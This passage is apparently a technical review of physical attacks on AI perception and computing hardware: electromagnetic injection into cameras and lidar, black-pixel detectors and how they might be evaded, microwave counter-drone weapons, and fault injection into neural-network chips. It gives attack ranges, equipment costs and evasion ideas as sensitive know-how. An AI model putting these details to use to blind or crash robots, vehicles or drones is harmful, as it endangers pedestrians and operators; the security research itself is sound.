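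To test the effect on AI models, the researchers showed 100 street scenes on a monitor to three of the cameras, added one purple band and passed the pictures to four object detectors. The average success rate ranged from 82.7% to 98.5%, depending on the detector, and reached at most 80.4% with two face detectors. An attack counted as a success if at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed category, which is easy in a busy street. A distant parked car that vanished counted as much as a pedestrian directly ahead. The bands made an object disappear in 77% of attempts, created one in 60% and changed the category of one in 28%, but the attacker did not choose which object. These figures show that object detectors perform badly when images contain purple bands, but they are much less informative about whether someone could hide a particular pedestrian.

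That kind of control came first in CCD cameras. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) injected whole pictures, in grey or colour, under normal light. A CCD sends all its pixels through one converter in a fixed order, so a false signal that changes as the pixels pass can build a picture point by point. Ren and colleagues found that interference could darken a pixel as well as brighten it, depending on whether the false wave was above or below zero when the converter took its reading. Köhler and colleagues had believed it could only brighten one. Ren and colleagues could also favour one colour over its neighbour in the same row. To position the picture, they used the camera's own electromagnetic emissions to detect when each frame and row began.

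The attack worked on all 15 commercial cameras the researchers tested, in their original metal cases. The nine analog surveillance cameras were more susceptible than the six digital ones. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the maximum brightening ranged from 114 to 156 levels across the analog cameras and from 41 to 103 across the digital ones. Most of the detailed tests used one analog camera at a distance of 7 cm. A directional antenna extended the range to 1 metre.

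The researchers added false flames to some pictures and hid real fires behind stripes in others. This cut the accuracy of two fire-detection models from between 77% and 83% to between 15% and 21%. Half the pictures contained fires, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, which means the attack reversed most of the models' answers. More than ten scanning programs decoded an injected QR code, and object detectors recognised false cars and people in at least 96% of night scenes. On two real microscopes, the researchers added a cancer pattern to the live image of a kidney sample.

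Like Jiang, Ji and colleagues, they mostly pointed the camera at a monitor, so neither the camera nor the scene moved. They also adjusted the injected colours beforehand by checking the camera's output, which an attacker could normally do only with another camera of the same model.

Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras, but later in 2025 *Rainbow Artifacts* described a closer match. Interference from an antenna about 5 cm from a CMOS sensor's cable produced semi-transparent red, green and blue bands across the picture. The researchers reported that no rows were missing, which distinguishes these bands from the purple ones. They think the signal reached the pixels before conversion, but they inferred this from the bands' appearance and left the cause to future work.

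They photographed 93 street scenes from a screen, with and without the bands, and tested six object detectors on the pictures. One detector found 72% of the labelled objects in normal pictures and 51% under attack, while another went from 74% to 73%. The experiment used a single sensor model on a small hobby computer with an exposed cable, so it does not show that a sealed camera would produce rainbows. The results do weaken the idea that interference can only make CMOS sensors lose rows. A 2026 review by Jiang and colleagues describes existing interference studies as often highly device-specific. For example, the two CMOS cameras that resisted Köhler's attack withstood one method at one distance, which does not show how they would respond to another.

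### What a person would notice

Purple bands and rainbows are obvious to anyone who looks at the picture. The noise that stopped the barcode reader is hard to see, and GhostShot's false objects are visible but may look real. Ren and colleagues asked 40 people to judge whether each of 24 images was genuine, when half were false. The participants were right 58% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They missed 54% of the false images, including 85% of the false cell images, and wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine QR codes. The researchers had carefully matched each false pattern to its background, which favoured the attacker, but they had also warned the participants that some images were false, a warning that a doctor or security guard would not have.

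Visible signs of an attack help only if someone notices them. A self-steering robot may pass thousands of frames to its model before a person looks at one, so even a bright purple band could go unnoticed long enough to matter. Software can do some of the checking. Ren and colleagues tried two programs designed to detect forged images. One usually failed to find the injected parts, while the other found signs of the attack in most cases.

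### False points and missing points in lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing light. The unit sends out a laser pulse, and a detector turns the returning echo into a small voltage. The distance R is

R = c × (t₁ − t₀) / 2

where t₀ is the time when the pulse leaves, t₁ the time when the echo arrives and c the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). Dividing by 2 allows for the journey out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 metres away. If interference shifts the apparent arrival time by two-thirds of a nanosecond, the object seems to move by 10 cm. The unit sweeps its laser across the surroundings and combines the measurements into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of dots.

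In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), Jin, Jiang and colleagues tested five commercial lidar units with an antenna 30 cm away. They removed points from all five, switched two off, and added false points to the only two on which they tried it.

| Lidar unit | Distances shifted | Points removed | Switched off | False points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | yes | all | yes | yes |
| RS-16 | yes | all | no | yes |
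| RS-Bpearl | no | some | no | not tested |
| RS-M1 | yes | some | yes | not tested |
| RS-M1P | yes | some | no | not tested |

The researchers suspected that points could disappear for two reasons. Strong interference might swamp the detector so that it missed the real echo, or it might disturb a sensor that monitors the unit's own condition, so that the unit registered a fault and discarded its measurements. To tell these apart, they slowly reduced the power of the attack. At some frequencies the points came back gradually, as they should if the detector was recovering. At others they all returned at once, which suggests that the unit had stopped registering a fault. The temperature reading on the VLP-16's diagnostic page, normally around 40 °C, jumped between −200 and 150 °C during an attack, which supports the second explanation.

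The switch-offs also began with a false fault. A lidar has to keep its laser moving, because a beam that stays on one spot could harm somebody's eyes. During the attack, the VLP-16's reported speed fell from 600 revolutions per minute to 19, and the unit shut down. It stayed off until someone restarted it, even though the interference had stopped. Jin and colleagues traced the false reading to the optical sensor that measures the motor's rotation. Manufacturers cannot simply remove this safety shutdown, but they could require a second measurement before the unit acts on a sudden change. Only the older units in the test switched off, and the researchers suspect that newer designs handle serious faults better.

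An attacker could hide an object from further away than they could switch off the lidar. On campus roads, with a VLP-16 lidar and one detection model, the attack hid a car from up to 5.5 metres. Within 1.5 metres it worked from every direction, because the whole point cloud disappeared. From 1 metre away, the antenna could point up to 35 degrees to the side and still hide the car. Switching off a lidar required an antenna within 30 or 50 cm, depending on the model. An attacker could get that close to a robot waiting at a kerb, but could hardly stay that close to a moving one.

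False points were harder to control because the researchers had to detect the lidar's own laser pulses and time their signal to match. They added more than 16,000 points to the VLP-16's data, mostly as a wall around the unit, whereas earlier laser attacks had added about 3,000. They also drew the outline of a pedestrian in the data of two units. Equipment costing $168 was enough for less demanding attacks, which shifted points, removed them or switched off the VLP-16.

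Jin and colleagues also hid a car from a moving lidar. The attack succeeded in 87% of frames when the attacker followed the victim's car and in 84% when the attacker stood at the roadside. These results are stronger evidence than the camera studies offer, because the distance and angle kept changing. However, the victim's car drove at less than 10 km/h, slower than a delivery robot at full speed, and the attacker stayed within about 4 metres. The researchers did not test a commercial self-driving vehicle, which would have other sensors and safety checks.

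### Black pixels as an alarm

Software cannot easily determine whether a bright spot in an ordinary picture is a street lamp or a false signal. Optically black pixels avoid this problem because they should stay dark wherever the camera is pointed. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, published in September 2026, proposes using them to detect false signals. Cameras already contain these pixels, so the method requires no extra hardware.

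In the simplest version, software compares the black pixels in each row with a threshold θ. Without an attack they contain only noise, n. An attack that adds δ escapes detection in one row if n + δ is no greater than θ. If N(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, the chance of escaping detection in r rows is

N(θ − δ)^r

provided that the rows are independent. Suppose an attack stays below the threshold in 90% of rows. Its chance of passing through 100 rows unnoticed is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. The same multiplication creates false alarms, however. In a picture with 1,944 rows, the noise in each row must stay below the threshold about 99.9986% of the time if no more than 2.7% of normal frames are to set off the alarm.

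The researchers also calculated the standard deviation of the black pixels' values across the whole frame, which measures how widely they vary. It averaged 1.5 in normal frames and 40.4 under attack. They tested the detector at various distances, angles, temperatures and cable lengths, mainly on one CMOS sensor and then on three others. It could detect attacks so weak that the stripes in the picture were barely noticeable. At 20 cm the black pixels no longer revealed the attack, but the picture showed no stripes either. Checking each frame took about a seventh of a millisecond on a small computer. A neural network did slightly better but needed at least 100 milliseconds, too long for a camera that delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

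The detector's ROC-AUC reached 99.6%, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked frame would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one 99.6% of the time. On the main test sensor, its equal error rate was 0.027. At the threshold that gives this rate, the detector misses 2.7% of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 2.7% of normal ones. The paper's abstract describes this rate as the lowest, but two other sensors had lower rates, 0.009 and 0.012, and one had a higher rate, 0.042.

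These rates are per frame. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would produce about 0.8 false alarms a second (30 × 0.027), or nearly 3,000 an hour, too many for a robot to stop for each one. The robot could instead stop only when several frames in a row agree. If errors in different frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once every half hour, and five in a row about once in 27 days. Five frames take a sixth of a second, during which a delivery robot at its top speed travels about 80 cm.

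The researchers use the same reasoning to argue that an attacker could almost never deceive the detector for a full second. They raise 0.027 to the 30th power and get a probability of about 10^−47. This figure is unreliable because successive frames are not independent. An attack just weak enough to escape notice in one frame will probably escape in the next, as long as nobody moves. Likewise, a faulty power supply may cause false alarms in every frame until someone repairs it. Only a long trial on a working robot could show how often errors come in such runs. The robot's designer would probably also choose a higher threshold than the equal-error-rate threshold, since nearly all frames in normal use are free of attacks.

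### Could an attacker spare the black pixels?

An attacker who knew about this alarm might try to change the picture without affecting the black pixels. In a CMOS sensor, every row ends with black pixels, and each row gathers light while the sensor reads out earlier rows. The detector's designers therefore argue that interference strong enough to change a row will also reach black pixels in that row or the next.

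This argument is convincing for interference that enters while the pixels are gathering charge, but weaker for the data line, which carries the pixel values one after another. The main test sensor had 16 columns of black pixels beside 2,592 ordinary ones. At 30 frames a second, those 16 take up about a tenth of a microsecond in each row. To evade the detector, an attacker would have to pause the signal for exactly that moment, almost 2,000 times per frame. The attacker could in principle get the timing from the camera's own emissions. *EM Eye* (2024) found that an eavesdropper can use such emissions to reconstruct the picture, in many cases from more than 2 metres away, which also weakens the assumption by Köhler and colleagues that an attacker cannot see what the camera records. But listening from 2 metres is much easier than transmitting with that precision, and nobody has reported doing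 both at once against this detector.

Attackers may find it easier to evade the alarm by making the receiving chip discard rows. The black pixels in a discarded row are lost with it, so the detector works only if the disturbance also reaches rows that survive. Jiang, Ji and colleagues noticed that the chip recorded the transmission errors and that the raw image files were shorter than usual during an attack. Software could therefore report the loss by comparing the number of rows received with the number expected, without examining any pixels.

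CCD cameras are harder to protect. Ren and colleagues suggested watching the black pixels as a defence, but their attack can vary the signal from pixel to pixel, so it might leave the black ones untouched. The designers of the CMOS detector say that their method may not work on CCDs. Köhler and colleagues proposed a check that suits CCDs better. The camera takes one frame with the shortest possible exposure at unpredictable moments, so an attacker cannot know when to avoid it. That frame should be almost black, so a strong signal in it must have come from interference. The camera loses one frame each time, and in bright sunlight even the shortest exposure may let in too much light for the test to work.

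Commercial sensors rarely give users access to their black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material instead. They consider this a close approximation because the two kinds differ only in their cover, but real black pixels sit at the edge of the chip and may pick up a different amount of interference. No one has tested an attack designed to avoid disturbing the black pixels. Even if the alarm worked perfectly, an attacker who only wants to stop the robot could do so by setting it off.

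### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor can show when the first is wrong. The simplest approach would extend the idea of a spare wire to a whole sensor by adding an identical camera that receives no light. Researchers have proposed such dummy sensors for simple devices such as thermometers. For cameras, Köhler and colleagues object that a dummy would double the size and probably the cost. It would also have to respond identically to interference, and with millions of pixels, small differences in wiring would cause false alarms or missed attacks.

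Two working cameras are more practical, preferably with different sensor models. Each model has its own vulnerable frequencies, so a signal tuned to one may have little effect on the other. The same applies to lidar, since the five units Jin and colleagues tested reacted at different frequencies. Combining a camera with a lidar also helps because they measure different things, and a false pedestrian would have to appear in both at the same place and time.

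Jin and colleagues tested part of this idea by computer. They shifted the lidar points in a large set of driving data by up to 10 cm and ran five detection models on the altered data, three of which also used camera pictures. All five kept at least 92% of their normal score. The models that combined the two sensors generally did better than those using lidar alone, although one that merged only the final results from each sensor did less well than the other two. The test was mild because the camera pictures were clean and the lidar points had moved only slightly. It did not cover cases where points disappear or both sensors are under attack.

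Cross-checking works best when the sensors fail independently. Suppose interference hides a pedestrian from the camera in one attempt out of ten, and from the lidar equally often. If the failures were independent, both sensors would miss the pedestrian once in 100 attempts. But if a single transmitter disturbed both sensors whenever the robot came close enough, they could fail together nearly once in ten.

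Interference can make a camera and lidar fail together in several ways. Electromagnetic energy spreads beyond its target, so one transmitter can disrupt both sensors, which may sit only a few centimetres apart on a robot. An attacker can also use two transmitters, each tuned to one sensor. Interference that travels through a shared power supply or ground wire reaches everything connected to it, so two otherwise separate sensors on the same supply are less independent than they look. Hiding an object from both sensors is also easier than faking one, because the attacker doesn't have to make two false detections match.

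Even when only one sensor fails, the robot needs a rule for what to do when the camera and lidar give different results. If it stops whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to interfere with both to hide a pedestrian, but can halt the robot by creating a false object in one. If it stops only when both detect an obstacle, a false object in one sensor has no effect, but hiding a pedestrian from one sensor is enough to cause a collision. The first rule usually suits a delivery robot, since an unnecessary stop on a pavement does little harm. On a motorway, a car's sudden braking is dangerous, so neither rule is safe against an attacker who can choose which sensor to disturb.

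## Interference that disables a device

High-power microwaves disable a device by inducing voltages throughout its electronics, which can be large enough to upset digital circuits or burn them out. According to *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study*, they affect most electronic equipment at high enough power but are too crude to change the target's data in a chosen way. Most public evidence comes from weapons that armies are developing against drones.

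### Jamming and microwaves

Radio jamming drowns out a signal the device needs, such as an operator's commands or satellite navigation. The electronics keep working, so the software can still respond. A jammed drone may turn back, land or continue along a programmed route, as the Polish technology site Spider's Web explains in *Nowa broń dosłownie usmaży drony. Testują mikrofalową tarczę* (2026). A drone that navigates with a camera and an onboard AI model needs neither signal, so jamming has little effect on it. Jamming also does not stop a drone that receives commands through an optical fibre, a type both sides use in Ukraine.

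Microwaves affect a drone whether or not it relies on a radio signal, because their energy couples directly into its circuits. A fibre-optic control cable picks up no interference, but metal wires still carry commands to the drone's motors. An onboard AI model is also vulnerable because it runs on ordinary chips. Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Unveils Prototype High Power Microwave System For Killing Drone Swarms* reports that the American company Epirus has demonstrated that its microwave system can defeat fibre-controlled drones. BAE Systems says its own prototype can do the same.

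### Upset, lock-up and permanent damage

In a temporary upset, a circuit misreads or miscalculates during the interference and then recovers by itself. This can happen in a drone, whose flight computer sets the speed of each motor by varying the length of voltage pulses on a wire. *Analysis of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Effects on PWM Command Interpretation* (Cho, Kim and Choi, 2026) models how interference shifts when a motor controller registers the start and end of a pulse, and tests the model on five commercial controllers. If the measured length changes enough, the controller reads a command to fly as a command to stop. *Experimental Study on the Coupling Mechanism of Sensors* describes an earlier test in which interference pulses disturbed a drone's accelerometer, which measures changes in its motion, and the motor speeds varied rapidly.

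In a lock-up, the device stays frozen after the interference ends, until someone restarts it. Very powerful lasers can cause this problem because each shot also produces an electromagnetic pulse. *Characterisation and Modelling of Ultrashort Laser-Driven Electromagnetic Pulses* reports currents of up to 6 amperes in the wires of a motor whose controller could supply less than 1.2 amperes. The controller froze and needed a hard reset after every shot, and a few shots could damage it permanently.

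Permanent damage means the part must be repaired or replaced. *Analysis of High-Power Electromagnetic Pulses Effect on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists such damage as burnt-out transistors, melted metal layers and fused wires inside chips.

When Lee, Kang and colleagues exposed a small commercial drone to strong electromagnetic pulses, the pulses mainly disrupted its motor commands rather than destroying its hardware. News reports, by contrast, usually say that microwaves burn out a drone's electronics. The difference hardly matters for a drone in the air, since the fall may wreck it anyway, but it is important for a robot or a server on the ground, which might recover from a disruption within a second but might need new parts if its hardware were destroyed.

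### The energy in a pulse

A microwave weapon can have enormous power for a very short time and still run from a generator on a truck. Take an illustrative source that emits 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, for 100 nanoseconds:

1,000,000,000 watts × 0.0000001 seconds = 100 joules

A 100-joule pulse carries about the energy needed to lift 10 kilograms by one metre. At 100 pulses a second, the source emits an average of 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles use. A real source draws more than this because it wastes some energy as heat. The peak power determines the voltage each pulse induces, while the average power determines how much fuel and cooling the weapon needs.

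Only a small part of the energy reaches any one drone. If the beam has widened to a circle 50 metres across, it covers about 2,000 square metres, and each square metre receives 0.05 joules per pulse. A drone with a tenth of a square metre facing the beam then intercepts at most 0.005 joules.

The simulations in *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) use failure thresholds of 0.001 to 0.01 joules for lightly shielded commercial drones and at least 0.1 joules for hardened ones. A single pulse was likely to stop a lightly shielded drone but had close to zero chance of stopping a hardened one. Firing many pulses rapidly can make up for a moderately low chance of success per pulse. If each pulse had a 5% chance and the pulses were independent, at least one in 100 would succeed 99.4% of the time. But repetition helps less than that in practice, because a drone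 that withstands one pulse will probably withstand the next from the same distance and angle.

These thresholds are assumptions in a model. Measurements usually give electric field strength in volts per metre. EMC standards require a typical commercial drone to withstand 10 volts per metre. In laboratory tests with radio waves like those from mobile-phone masts, six popular models typically went into an uncontrolled descent at 30 volts per metre or more, which is only nine times the power of the field they must withstand. A drone could meet such a field within about 20 metres of a mast, so it could fail this way without an attack.

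Pulse tests have used much stronger fields. One drone's onboard computer crashed at 7,500 volts per metre, and Lee, Kang and colleagues exposed a hovering drone to 55,000 volts per metre. These field strengths can't be compared directly with those of steady waves, because a short pulse delivers less energy than a steady wave of the same strength. The effect also depends on the drone's angle and the length of its cables. *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing* notes that no complete standard method exists for testing complex electronic systems against high-power microwave weapons. A manufacturer's claim that its drone is hardened therefore means little unless the manufacturer also gives the test conditions.

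### Counter-drone systems in 2025 and 2026

Epirus's Leonidas has the best public record. Epirus (2025) reported that it disabled all 61 drones flown against it at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, in August 2025, including 49 with one pulse. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), whose reporter was the only journalist there, confirms that all 49 failed at once. The audience was invited, and Epirus arranged the flights to suit spectators and the site's range restrictions. Epirus's announcement gives no distances. Scoles's *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* reports that an Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down a swarm of 12 drones in New Mexico in June 2026.

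The British Army tested a demonstrator of a radio-wave weapon, built by a group of companies under Thales, at a firing range in Wales. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports that soldiers defeated two swarms in a single engagement. The government's total of more than 100 drones defeated covers all the trials, but a success rate cannot be calculated without the number flown. A sergeant who operated the weapon praised it but hoped for more range and power, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms* by DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement body.

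The evidence for the other systems is weaker. BAE Systems told Defense Daily that tests of its only prototype went well, but gave no results. The Turkish company Aselsan published a video of its Ejderha system, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*. The reported range of China's Hurricane 3000 comes from an expert at its state-owned maker, Norinco, whom TechRadar cites in *Forget lasers and missiles, China wants to kill drones*.

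| System | Drones stopped | Stated range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonidas (United States) | 61 of 61, then 12 of 12 | about 2 km | maker's count for the 61, with a reporter present for the 49; Army demonstration for the 12; press reports for the range |
| Thales demonstrator (Britain) | more than 100 in all trials | up to 1 km | government statement |
| BAE Systems prototype | no figure | no figure | maker's word only |
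| Ejderha (Turkey) | 51 at once | no figure | maker's video only |
| Hurricane 3000 (China) | no figure | more than 3 km | maker's word only |

A beam wide enough to stop a swarm can also disable nearby equipment. *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* (Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Congress, warns that operators must shield their own electronics or keep them out of range. At Camp Atterbury, Leonidas hit one of two drones flying close together and left the other unaffected, which suggests that it can limit its effect to a target. However, a result from one chosen pair of drones is weak evidence that it would spare a pacemaker or a delivery robot behind the target.

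Better evidence may come from a year-long trial at American bases, where soldiers will operate the weapons themselves. Military Times' *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (2026) reports that Leonidas is the only microwave system among the four selected. The trial will also measure costs. British officials estimate 10 pence a shot, but the American programme's director, Matt Ross, objects that such estimates omit the purchase price, which matters most for a weapon that rarely fires.

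### What hardening a small drone involves

The usual remedies for electromagnetic interference did not protect the drone that Lee, Kang and colleagues studied. Ferrite beads, rings of magnetic material around a cable, weaken interference that affects both wires of a pair equally, but the pulse affected the wires in the drone's arms unequally, so the interference looked like part of the motor signal. Many filters also need a connection to earth, which a flying drone does not have. Shielding the whole body worked, and the researchers suggest special filters on the motor wires as an alternative.

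An aluminium shielding box measuring 10 by 10 by 3 centimetres, with walls 1 millimetre thick, would weigh about 86 grams, a third of the weight of a 250-gram drone. Foil a tenth as thick would weigh less than 9 grams, and could work in principle because microwave currents flow only in the outermost few thousandths of a millimetre of the metal.

Even the heavier shielding box would cover only the drone's central circuit board, not the wires along its arms. The camera, radio antennas and motors all need openings or connections that can let energy in. Much of the cost therefore lies in filters, conductive seals and cooling, and every added gram shortens the flight. On a larger ground robot, the same shield is a much smaller share of the weight, so the maker has less reason to leave it out.

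### Data centres

A server contains the same kinds of chips and wires as a drone, but a metal case surrounds it and walls keep strangers away. Distance defeats most published IEMI attacks but protects a server less well against a weapon. In *Susceptibility of electronic systems to high-power microwaves*, Bäckström and Lövstrand (2004) drew on more than a decade of Swedish military research, including tests on computers, cars and security systems, and concluded that sabotage could work from about a kilometre. This conclusion comes from tests of equipment, not from an attack, and none of the counter-drone trials described above involved a data centre. In pulse tests on personal computers, also published in 2004, newer generations were more susceptible than older ones, but today's servers have different cases, cables and chips.

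An attack could also stop a data centre without damaging its servers. In an assessment of IEMI and the American power grid, the engineering firm Metatech examines energy arriving through the air separately from energy injected into cables, and analyses how interference enters power lines. A data centre depends on those lines, on backup generators with electronic controls, and on pumps and fans that cool the chips. If the cooling controls lock up, the servers have to shut down.

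A microwave weapon affects one site, so keeping a copy of the model in another region is a good defence against it. A copy is a poor defence against a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which would create an electromagnetic pulse over a vast area and might hit both sites and the grid between them.

Operators can shield a whole building or only the most important rooms, such as those with network controls and stored weights. A 40 dB shield would reduce a field of 1,000 volts per metre to 10 if every door has a conductive seal and every power cable has a filter. Optical fibre can carry data through the shield. Shielding might also be necessary if owners install microwave weapons to keep drones away. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, told Axios that stadiums, ports and airports will need Leonidas, the company's microwave weapon, and these sites contain a lot of unshielded electronics.

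### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call a system available if it works when people need it. Losing availability can be dangerous, although engineers often treat it as the safe outcome. A delivery robot that stops on a pavement is usually safe, but one that stops halfway across a road is in danger, and a drone that shuts down in the air falls. A hospital that relies on a remote model to sort urgent cases may lose access to it when it is most needed, so staff need a way to work without it.

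Jamming normally leaves the onboard computer able to carry out a safe response, such as landing, but microwaves can disable the computer itself. The device then needs safety parts that work without it, like the mechanical brake on Serve Robotics' machines. A locked-up computer is harder to handle than a loss of power, because the motors may keep following its last command. At 11 miles per hour, a robot travels nearly 5 metres in a second. A watchdog timer, a small circuit that monitors a regular signal from the computer, can cut power to the motors when the signal stops. The same microwave pulse might disturb the watchdog, so it needs its own shielding and short wires.

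Drones have even less time. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls ½ × 9.8 × t² metres in t seconds, so a drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground after about 3.2 seconds. If its computer restarts within one second, the drone has fallen about 5 metres and may recover, but a restart that takes five seconds is too late. A parachute can help if it has its own power and trigger, but it needs enough height to open.

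The right response for a ground robot depends on where it is when it detects interference. On a pedestrian crossing, a robot whose remaining sensors agree should finish crossing slowly and stop on the far side. If it cannot rely on any of its sensors, moving could injure someone and standing still could cause a collision, so its maker should plan for that case before allowing it onto the road.

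## Faults injected into a running processor

In fault injection, an attacker disturbs one chip, sometimes for only a few billionths of a second, and the chip keeps running with a wrong result. The effect is much narrower than that of a microwave weapon, which disturbs all of a device's electronics at once. Researchers first used fault injection against encryption, where a single faulty calculation can reveal a secret key, and later against neural networks.

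### Why signals must settle before the clock ticks

A processor works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small storage cells called registers take in the values on their input wires and hold them until the next tick. Between ticks, the values pass through logic circuits that add, multiply or compare them, and the results must reach the next registers in time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks*, give the condition as:

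T_clk > D_clk2q + D_pMax + T_setup − T_skew

- T_clk is the time between two ticks.
- D_clk2q is the time a register takes to put out its value after a tick.
- D_pMax is the time the slowest path through the logic takes.
- T_setup is how long a result must hold steady before the next tick.
- T_skew is the difference between the moments when the tick reaches the two registers.

Suppose a chip's clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds. If the register's delay is 0.5 nanoseconds, the slowest path takes 8, the setup time is 0.5 and there is no clock skew, the total is 9 nanoseconds, which leaves 1 to spare. If a signal is still changing when the tick arrives, the register may stay between 0 and 1 for a time before settling at either value.

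A clock glitch makes one tick arrive early. If the tick comes after 8 nanoseconds instead of 10, the slowest results aren't ready in time, but faster ones are.

A voltage glitch slows the logic instead. Transistors pass less current when the supply voltage drops, so each one takes longer to switch the next. The delay is proportional to

[2V_th / (V − V_th) + ln(3 − 4V_th / V)] / (V − V_th)

where V is the supply voltage and V_th is the threshold at which a transistor begins to conduct. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, a dip from 1.2 to 1.1 volts lengthens the delay by 19%. The slowest path in the example then takes about 9.5 nanoseconds, the total rises to 10.5, and the register may store a wrong value. A brief rise in voltage can do the same, because the supply swings back below its normal level afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which clock and voltage glitches produced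 identical faults, as the timing condition would suggest.

An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces voltages in the chip's wiring, mainly near the coil. The pulse may slow signals down, as a voltage dip does, or disturb a register just as it takes in a value. Experiments suggest that both can happen in the same attack. Laser light releases charge in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a bit directly, without breaking the timing condition.

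### Access, precision and cost

The table combines estimates from Liu and colleagues with those of Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*

| Method | What the attacker must reach | What it affects | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | the power line | the whole chip | $30 to $600 |
| Clock glitch | an external clock line | every circuit on that clock, at a chosen tick | $50 to $600 |
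| Electromagnetic pulse | a point just above the chip | one region of the chip | a few hundred dollars home-made, about $30,000 for a laboratory bench |
| Laser | the bare silicon | as little as one bit | $500 home-made, about $100,000 for a laboratory bench |

Lasers are the most precise of the four, but the attacker has to remove the chip's package and sometimes grind down the silicon, which can destroy the chip. Some chips also carry light sensors to detect such attacks. Electromagnetic pulses pass through an ordinary plastic package.

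Researchers disagree about how difficult clock glitches are to carry out. Breier and Hou call them the simplest method, while *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes them as harder than voltage glitches, though more predictable. The difficulty depends on where the chip gets its clock signal. A smart card takes its signal from outside, so an attacker can replace it, but a chip that generates its own clock has no external clock line to disturb.

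A survey by Liu and colleagues lists success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. These figures come from separate experiments on different targets, so they don't reliably show which method works best. The survey also cites precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time.

### How a fault travels through a neural network

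A neural network calculates in layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. A typical image classifier starts with convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the picture to find features such as edges. Between these layers, a step called ReLU sets negative values to zero, and another called pooling merges neighbouring values into one. Near the end, a fully connected layer calculates a score for each class, such as "shirt" or "boot". The classifier then picks the class with the highest score, a step called argmax.

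Many faults disappear before they reach the network's output. If a fault turns a 3 into −40, ReLU changes it to 0, and the network loses only one feature. When pooling keeps the largest of four values, an error in one of the other three has no effect unless it makes that value the largest. Any error that remains is one wrong number among the many that the next layer adds up.

No later layer can dilute an error in the final scores, but whether the error changes the answer depends on its direction. Suppose the scores are 60 for "shirt", 50 for "coat" and −20 for "boot". A fault that raises the score for "boot" to 100 changes the answer from "shirt" to "boot", while a fault that lowers it to −100 leaves the answer unchanged.

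A skipped instruction can do more damage than a wrong number because programs run most of a network in loops. If the processor skips the instruction that sends it back to the start of a loop, it leaves out all the remaining rounds.

### Skipping one instruction

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) injected faults into a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, as it ran an image classifier. The classifier sorted greyscale pictures of clothing into ten categories and got 77 of 100 test pictures right. The researchers used a laser and electromagnetic pulses to make the processor skip one instruction at a time.

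The first attack cut short the loop over the 32 filters in the image classifier's first layer. In simulations, stopping around the 17th filter left accuracy between 75% and 82%, depending on the set of pictures, so the later filters contributed little. Stopping at the start reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. The classifier then tended to repeat its previous answer, because the results for the last picture were still in memory. A door camera with this weakness could admit a stranger straight after recognising an employee. Clearing the memory between pictures would prevent this. Results from electromagnetic pulses on the real chip closely matched the simulations, except when a pulse had no effect or crashed the board.

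Next the researchers attacked the biases, constants that a network adds to its sums. Skipping one step could replace a bias with a much larger number. Accuracy fell to between 26% and 41% with the laser and between 35% and 56% with electromagnetic pulses, depending on which of four biases they hit. One of these faults made the classifier label about half the pictures "T-shirt". Disabling ReLU in the same layer lowered accuracy less, to 74% with the laser and 61% with pulses.

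The software also affects how much damage a fault does. When Gaine and colleagues simulated a different program for the convolutional layers, skipping a single instruction made the network label 98 of 100 pictures "T-shirt". A maker therefore cannot assume that a result for one version of a program will hold after an update.

### Pulses at a commercial AI chip

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB device with a chip designed to run neural networks. For *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues removed the device's plastic case and performed 10 million injections while it classified handwritten digits. Most of the faults only caused system errors. When the researchers repeated the promising attacks, 21% produced a wrong digit, 32% a system error and 47% no successful fault.

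They also traced the wrong values through the network. In one case, values such as −1.5 and −2.1 in the first fully connected layer became 2,046 and 2,044, and the classifier chose a wrong digit with complete confidence. In another, many values in an earlier layer changed by about 1 on average. The probability assigned to the correct digit fell from 98% to 24%, and a wrong digit had the highest probability, at 34%. A third kind of fault slightly altered about 300 values in the first layer, and the classifier still chose the correct digit.

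Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested the same product with three larger image classifiers. They fired one pulse per trial at a spot they had already found to be sensitive, and measured accuracy on 512 pictures. Of 1,536 trials, 736 had no measurable effect, 109 changed the accuracy slightly, 378 made it collapse and 313 stopped the device from working. After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% until someone reloaded the model, but the stick kept returning answers as usual.

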